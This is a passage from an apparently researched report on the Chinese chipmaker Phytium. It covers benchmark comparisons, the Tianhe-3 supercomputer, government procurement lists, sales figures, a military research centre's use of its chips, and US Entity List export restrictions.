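The team tested 17 layers from three well-known networks, each with three batch sizes, and took the median of 100 runs. nFFT was 1.01 to 1.62 times as fast as wFFT on AlexNet and 1.06 to 1.50 times as fast on ResNet. On VGG it was up to 1.84 times as fast, but it was slower on some layers. wFFT appears to be the same group's earlier work, so these figures measure progress over their own software. The comparison included no other chip. Because the processor's counters could not distinguish local requests from distant ones, the team had only indirect evidence for the cause of the gain, mainly a lower rate of cache misses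 in most cases.

*NUMA-Aware Optimization of Sparse Matrix-Vector Multiplication on ARMv8-Based Many-Core Architectures* applies a similar idea to sparse matrices on the same chip and also reorders each matrix to use the caches better.

### Tianhe-3 and the Matrix processors

Supercomputer users are more likely than most to put this much work into their programs, and NUDT tried Phytium's chip in its next large machine. Published accounts of a 2018 prototype of Tianhe-3 describe two kinds of node, one with the FT-2000+/64 and the other with the Matrix-2000+, an accelerator NUDT designed.

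The full Tianhe-3 relies on a later NUDT chip, the MT-3000. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026), which used Tianhe-3 to simulate the steel in nuclear reactor vessels, reports that the machine has more than 110,000 nodes. The MT-3000 combines 16 general-purpose cores with 96 control cores and 1,536 accelerator cores. Its peak is 11.5 teraflops (11,500 gigaflops), about 20 times that of the FT-2000+/64. The general-purpose cores may share some ancestry with Phytium's, but published descriptions of the chip's layout do not identify their design. Tianhe-3's speed is therefore evidence of what NUDT can design and should not count as a result for Phytium.

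The peak speed of Tianhe-3 is uncertain. The steel study gives 1.6 exaflops (1,600 petaflops), and 3DTested's *China's secretive Tianhe 3 supercomputer uses homegrown hybrid CPU* reports 1.57 exaflops. But 110,000 chips at 11.5 teraflops each come to about 1.27 exaflops. Either the machine has many more chips or one of the other figures refers to a different configuration.

*Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (2026) reports that a smaller prototype with the MT-3000 reached a measured 9.6 petaflops on Linpack, 80% of its 12-petaflop peak. Linpack solves a large set of equations and is used for the usual ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. It suits accelerators much better than sparse-matrix calculations do.

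Outsiders have had to piece together details of the hardware from papers like these. The secrecy is probably a response to US export restrictions, because an official parts list would show American regulators which suppliers to target. This motive is a guess, since the papers describe the machine but don't explain why so little is public.

### The cloud record of 2026

In August 2026, Phytium announced that China Telecom's Tianyi Cloud, running on the 80-core S5000C-E, had scored 168.2 on the SPEC Cloud IaaS 2018 benchmark, and called the score a world record. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body that publishes standard benchmarks, lists the score in its results for the second quarter of 2026, with China Telecom Cloud as the tester (SPEC, 2026).

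The benchmark rates a whole cloud platform, including its servers, storage, network and management software. It starts many copies of two applications, a database and a program that sorts data into clusters. The score is the sum of the results from all valid copies, as China Telecom Cloud (2023) explained after an earlier test. A larger cloud can run more copies, so it can score higher with the same or a slower processor.

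SPEC's lists for the second and fourth quarters of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 contain useful comparisons. The score per copy below is the score divided by the number of copies and is not an official SPEC measure. Scalability is the share of its original speed that a copy keeps once the cloud is full.

| Quarter | Tester | Processor | Copies | Score | Score per copy | Scalability | Average time to start a virtual machine |
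|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | China Telecom Cloud | Huawei Kunpeng 920 | 125 | 148.6 | 1.19 | 89.0% | 29 s |
| Q4 2025 | Shandong University | Huawei Kunpeng 920 | 136 | 153.7 | 1.13 | 95.2% | 30 s |
| Q1 2026 | Inspur | Hygon | 126 | 154.9 | 1.23 | 91.6% | 27 s |
| Q2 2026 | China Telecom Cloud | Phytium S5000C-E | 160 | 168.2 | 1.05 | 85.9% | 47 s |

The Phytium cloud has the highest total of the four, so the claim of a record is plausible. It also has the lowest score per copy, the lowest scalability and the slowest start times. The fairest comparison is with China Telecom Cloud's own Kunpeng system of a year earlier, which ran a version of the same cloud software. The Phytium system ran 28% more copies and scored 13% higher. Neither its record total nor its lower score per copy establishes whether the chip is faster or slower, because the summary tables omit the number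 of servers and a tester can pack more copies onto each one.

A "world first" claim on this benchmark can also refer to a narrow category. In 2023 China Telecom Cloud claimed that title with a score of 63, in a category limited to Arm platforms of a particular size. The S5000C-E result is better read as evidence that a large operator can run 1,039 virtual machines on Phytium servers under a demanding load, which is relevant for a chip aimed at government and telecom data centres.

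### Against Intel, AMD and Huawei

The D3000, Phytium's eight-core desktop chip from 2024, can be compared more directly. jia.je's *SPEC CPU 2017 Rate*, a collection of benchmark results, includes tests by the blogger David Huang. They run one copy of each program in a set of everyday programs, such as a compiler and a file compressor, so they largely measure the speed of a single core. The results are unofficial estimates, and higher is better.

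| Processor | Score |
|---|---|
| AMD Ryzen 9 9950X | 12.6 |
| Intel Core i9-13900K | 11.5 |
| Huawei Kunpeng 920 (newer core) | 6.00 |
| Loongson 3A6000 | 4.29 |
| Phytium D3000 | 4.24 |
| Loongson 3A5000 | 3.04 |

A D3000 core was about a third as fast as AMD's core and 71% as fast as Huawei's newer core. Huawei has used the Kunpeng 920 name for two quite different cores, and the older one scored only 3.10 to 3.65 in jia.je's own tests.

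The difference between Phytium and the Loongson 3A6000 is too small to be meaningful, because results for the Loongson chip alone range from 4.17 to 5.11 in jia.je's collection, depending on the compiler (the software that turns source code into instructions) and its settings. Differences in compiler and settings cannot explain a threefold gap with AMD.

Clock speed explains most of that gap. The AMD chip runs at up to 5.7 gigahertz, about 2.3 times the D3000's 2.5 gigahertz. The AMD core also does about 1.3 times as much work per clock cycle. Phytium's core is thus closer to AMD's in work per cycle than in overall performance, although buyers care about overall performance. A better manufacturing process or changes to the core might allow a faster clock, but the test cannot separate their effects.

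The D3000's cores work well together on suitable tasks. In a user-uploaded result from Geekbench, another benchmark, the processor scored 812 points with one core and 5,566 with all eight, or 6.9 times as many. Users have also uploaded D2000 and S5000C results to public databases, but these often cover a single machine, with no competing processor tested alongside it. Comparable tests of the S2500 are harder to find.

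The S5000C and S5000C-E server chips use the same FTC862 core as the D3000. If performance scales with clock speed, one core would score roughly 3.6 in the S5000C and 4.4 in the S5000C-E, while AMD's recent Zen 5 server chips scored between 8.4 and 10.3 in jia.je's tests. The Phytium figures are rough estimates because the server chips' caches and memory differ from the D3000's. A server can compensate for slow cores by having many of them, if its memory can supply them with data fast enough. Measuring how well the S5000C-E does this would require testing all 80 cores against a complete Intel, AMD or Huawei server processor with the same software.

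## Trade and government records: buyers, military links and US restrictions

Phytium claims to have sold more than ten million processors, although its cores are much slower than AMD's or Intel's. Much of the demand comes from Xinchuang (信创), China's programme to replace foreign hardware and software in government offices and in industries such as banking, telecoms and energy. Buyers under the programme mostly compare Phytium with other Chinese suppliers, so its slower speed matters less than it would on an open market.

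Estimates of the programme's size are rough. *信创框架报告* (刘 et al., 2023), a study for the broker Zheshang Securities, put the cost of replacing everything in government and eight industries by 2027 at 1.56 trillion yuan. About 512 billion yuan of that work was complete by the end of 2022, and the study expected the industries to account for roughly three-quarters of the rest. However, its yearly figures for 2023 to 2027 add up to 753 billion yuan, while its stated total for those years is 658 billion.

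### The approved-processor lists

Fortune (2024) reported that purchasing rules of 26 December 2023 limited government departments to "safe and reliable" processors. *Beijing blocks use of Intel and AMD chips in government computers* (McMorrow, Liu and Liu, 2024) described a parallel drive in state-owned companies. The state testing agency, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, published its first list of approved products the same day as the rules. According to an excerpt on OODA Loop, a security news site, the list had 18 processors, all from Chinese companies, including Phytium.

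To have a chip assessed, a company must submit its full development documents and code. The Financial Times reported that the main criterion is how much of the design, development and production takes place in China, which makes approval hard for Intel or AMD to get. Two procurement officials told the newspaper that they still had some leeway to buy computers with foreign processors.

In May 2024 the agency introduced two grades, the higher of which is Level II. 何 and 黄 (2024) reproduced that month's list for the broker Chasing Securities in *安可测评结果出炉，信创订单有望释放*.

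| Maker | Level II | Level I |
|---|---|---|
| Phytium | S5000C, D3000, E2000 | none |
| Loongson | 3A5000 (DA version), 3A6000, 3C5000, 3D5000 | 2K2000 |
| Huawei (HiSilicon) | Kunpeng 920 V200, Kirin 9000C | none |
| Hygon | C86-4G | C86-4G-L |
| Zhaoxin | none | KH-40000 |
| Sunway | none | SW-WY831 |

Phytium's server, desktop and embedded chips all received the higher grade, Level II. Seven other processors did too, so the grade gives Phytium no advantage over Huawei, Hygon or most of Loongson's range. Level II does not require a Chinese instruction set, since Hygon's chips use x86 and Phytium's use Arm. The agency assesses a product's core technology and security, and whether its maker can keep developing and supplying it. 何 and 黄 do not list speed among the criteria.

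Phytium's chips are often sold with Kylin, a Linux-based operating system from another CEC company. CEC calls the combination the PK system, after their initials. Programmers have to adapt an operating system to each new processor and motherboard, and then adapt office software to the operating system, so a pair that already works together saves buyers a lot of work. The May 2024 list included Kylin's desktop and server systems, both at Level I, like every other operating system on it.

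Computers with Phytium processors are also offered with operating systems other than Kylin. The shortlist for one framework purchase in Zhejiang province included 27 desktop computers with Phytium's D2000, priced at 3,499 to 4,249 yuan each. Most came with a choice of Kylin or two other Chinese operating systems. The brands included Inspur and Unigroup, whose affiliates own small stakes in Phytium.

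Phytium also publicises endorsements from the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), the central body that oversees CEC. Phytium (2026) announced in January that SASAC had included the S5000C in a recommended catalogue of 263 products and technologies. In May Phytium reported that the D3000M was among SASAC's top ten digital achievements by central state-owned companies. These endorsements can help Phytium sell to other state companies, but they are weak evidence of quality because SASAC was promoting the work of companies it supervises.

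### Base stations, servers and laptops

Phytium had a more concrete success with China Mobile's purchase of indoor 5G equipment for 2025 and 2026. These small, low-power base stations fill coverage gaps inside buildings and in crowded places. All five winning suppliers used the S5000C-M, and Phytium's chief scientist, Dou Qiang, put the order at 8,000 base stations. Chen described it as the first large-scale use of a Chinese processor in this type of station.

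China Mobile had helped to design the chip, which makes the clean sweep less surprising. Equipment makers were competing for the order, so the result does not show that the S5000C-M beat other processors. Chen also reported that the equipment used over 40% less power than foreign x86 platforms and ranked first in a large-capacity field test in Fujian, but did not name the competing products. The order is also small for Phytium. Even with several processors in each station, 8,000 stations would need only a few per cent of the roughly two million chips Phytium delivers a year.

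China Great Wall (中国长城) is the best-documented buyer. In its 2024 annual report, the company said it expected desktops with the D3000 to make up more than half of its terminal sales. It also launched an artificial intelligence (AI) server with S5000C processors and eight Chinese graphics cards, and adapted it to a version of Kylin for AI work. The graphics cards do most of the arithmetic, while the Phytium processors run the operating system and supply the cards with data. China Great Wall said its AI servers could train models with tens of billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. This capacity depends much more on the cards and the links between them than on the Phytium processors.

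By 2026 the range included the N80 and N90 laptops, which use the D3000M processor, and servers with the 80-core S5000C-E. 庄, 何 and 张 (2026), in *“信创+AI”双轮驱动，飞腾生态产品落地*, reported that the N90 Pro ran a model with eight billion parameters under Kylin V11. They also wrote that the new server matched high-end products in tests, but gave no scores. They recommended buying China Great Wall's shares.

According to Phytium, more than 50 server products used the S5000C-E by August 2026, and the sectors using them included public security, finance and transport. China Telecom's cloud is one confirmed user.

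### How many chips Phytium sells

Phytium delivered 1.5 million processors in 2020, up from 200,000 in 2019, according to Caixin's *Chinese Chipmaker’s Shipments Surge 650% on Strong Domestic Demand* (2020). About 80% of the 2020 total, or 1.2 million chips, went to government clients. For 2021 Phytium reported over two million chips and revenue above two billion yuan, or about 1,000 yuan per chip. This average suggests that most were desktop and embedded processors, since large server chips normally cost far more.

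TrendForce's *China's Phytium Hits 10 Million CPU Sales* (2024) reported in December 2024 the claim that Phytium had sold ten million CPUs. If about 3.7 million of those were sold from 2019 to 2021, and few before then, about 6.3 million were sold over the next three years, or 2.1 million a year. Phytium's sales therefore seem to have stopped growing quickly after 2021, but they did not collapse.

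All of these totals come from Phytium. TrendForce took the ten million figure from TechNews, which had taken it from Tom's Hardware, so these reports don't independently confirm it. China Great Wall's reported purchases are firmer evidence, but they cover only one customer. There appears to be no independent count of Phytium's share of the Xinchuang market.

### The aerodynamics centre's supercomputer

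In April 2021, The Washington Post reported that Phytium's chips were in a supercomputer at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center (CARDC), a military research complex in Sichuan. A major general in the People's Liberation Army directs the centre, which has 18 wind tunnels. The United States has restricted exports to CARDC since 1999, on the grounds that it contributes to the spread of missiles.

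CARDC scientists published papers in 2018 and 2019 describing calculations on the supercomputer with Phytium's 1500 and 2000 series chips. The papers do not discuss hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Former US officials and Western analysts, many of whom spoke anonymously, made the link to missile work.

Their account is plausible. Designers of a hypersonic missile have to analyse heat, lift and drag for hundreds or thousands of configurations, and Iain Boyd, an aerospace researcher at the University of Colorado, told the newspaper that this could take a decade without supercomputers. CARDC does a lot of hypersonic research, so it probably used its supercomputer for some of it. But designers of civil aircraft need similar calculations, and the papers do not link the chips to any particular weapon. The evidence that a military institution used Phytium's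 processors is therefore strong, but the evidence that it used them to develop missiles is weaker.

Phytium did not respond to the newspaper. The Taipei Times reported that Alchip, the Taiwanese company that handled the last stage of Phytium's chip design and dealt with TSMC on its behalf, had a written assurance from Phytium that none of its products were for military purposes. Alchip's finance chief added that Phytium had described its customers as civilian. These assurances are hard to reconcile with CARDC's papers. Phytium may not have known where every chip ended up, since many users buy through server makers and distributors, but it is more likely to have known about an order as conspicuous as a supercomputer for a military centre.

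Taiwan News reported that TSMC denied knowing of any TSMC product destined for military use. The denial does not conflict with CARDC's papers and could well be true, because TSMC dealt with Phytium through Alchip. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian objected to the US restrictions, accusing Washington of abusing its power to preserve a technological monopoly, but did not address who used the chips.

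China Great Wall, Phytium's largest shareholder, also has a defence business, which sells specialised communications equipment, special-purpose computers and marine sensors. The division had revenue of 2.68 billion yuan in 2024, 19% of the company's total. China Great Wall's annual report does not identify the processors in these products, so the division's existence alone does not show that the military uses Phytium's chips.

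### The Entity List decision

On 8 April 2021 the US Commerce Department put Phytium on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. An organisation can be listed if there is "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. This standard is well short of proof in court, and the government does not have to publish the facts. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury adds names by majority vote and removes or changes entries by unanimous vote.

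The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) gives the same reasons for listing Phytium and six other bodies, namely four national supercomputing centres and two chip design organisations. The bureau accuses them of acquiring American items for activities that support China's military actors, its military modernisation "and/or" its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The "and/or" leaves unclear which of the three applies to Phytium. The notice does not mention CARDC.

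Anyone exporting an item covered by US export rules to Phytium now needed a licence, with no exceptions, and officials would review applications with a presumption of denial. The rules cover software as well as goods. Phytium was a customer of Cadence and Synopsys, two American companies whose programs engineers use to lay out and check a chip's circuits. Few designers of advanced processors work without programs from at least one of them.

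The 2021 decision did not cover every chip that a foreign factory makes with American tools. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) narrowed this gap for Phytium and 27 other Chinese organisations already on the list, including NUDT and Phytium's rival Hygon. A foreign-made item now needs a licence if the supplier knows that one of the 28 is involved in the transaction and the item either is the direct product of certain American technology or software or comes from a plant that depends on such technology. Most advanced foundries use American equipment, so the rule applies to factories in Taiwan and elsewhere.

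The 2022 notice also gives more detail about the reasons. After mentioning the 2021 additions, it refers to computing facilities "located at these entities" that design hypersonic missiles, stealth technologies and nuclear weapons. That description fits a supercomputing centre much better than a company that designs and sells chips. The notice's next sentence names Phytium as a chip developer but includes no separate evidence of what the company did.

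In December 2024, TrendForce described Phytium as still on the Entity List, and no later removal is known. Suppliers need a licence to provide Phytium with American components and are very unlikely to get one. The article overstates this restriction by repeating a statement that Phytium cannot legally import or use such components.

### Who makes the chips now

Alchip stopped all production for Phytium within days of the 2021 decision. Phytium had provided about 39% of Alchip's 2020 revenue, or nearly 100 million US dollars. Alchip's shares fell 34% in four trading sessions, according to the Taipei Times (2021). But sales to other customers more than replaced the lost revenue. Alchip (2022) reported that its 2021 revenue rose 55% to a record 372 million dollars.

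TSMC stopped taking new orders from Phytium but planned to complete earlier ones, according to *US-China tech war* (Feng and Pan, 2021). Feng and Pan relied on one unnamed person, and TSMC would say only that it followed export rules. Their account is more credible because Taiwan's economy minister, Wang Mei-hua, said publicly that the island's chip companies would comply with the US restrictions (阿思达克, *台晶片商跟随美国对7间中国企业及政府实验室制裁 世芯电子受累股价暴跌*).

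Those earlier orders and existing stock may explain how Phytium still increased its deliveries in 2021, but they probably did not supply the 80-core S5000C-E, which reached customers about five years later. Phytium must have found another manufacturer, obtained a licence or kept some access to its old manufacturer. No reliable public source identifies who makes the S5000C, D3000 or S5000C-E, or what manufacturing process is used.

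A mainland Chinese foundry most likely makes the S5000C and D3000. The approval agency put both chips in its higher grade, and it gives most weight to work done in China, including production. The grade is consistent with domestic manufacture but does not prove it, because the agency has not published its assessment of each chip. Phytium's description of its 2020 chip, the D2000, is weaker evidence. The company called it a 14-nanometre chip, a label used by SMIC, the largest mainland foundry, while TSMC calls its process of that generation 16-nanometre. However, chip designers use these labels loosely, and the D2000 is an older product from before the restrictions.

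Whoever makes Phytium's newer chips has good reason not to disclose it. Under the 2022 rule, a foundry that relies on American equipment could face penalties for supplying Phytium without a licence, and a mainland foundry could lose access to the foreign machines, spare parts and maintenance it still needs.
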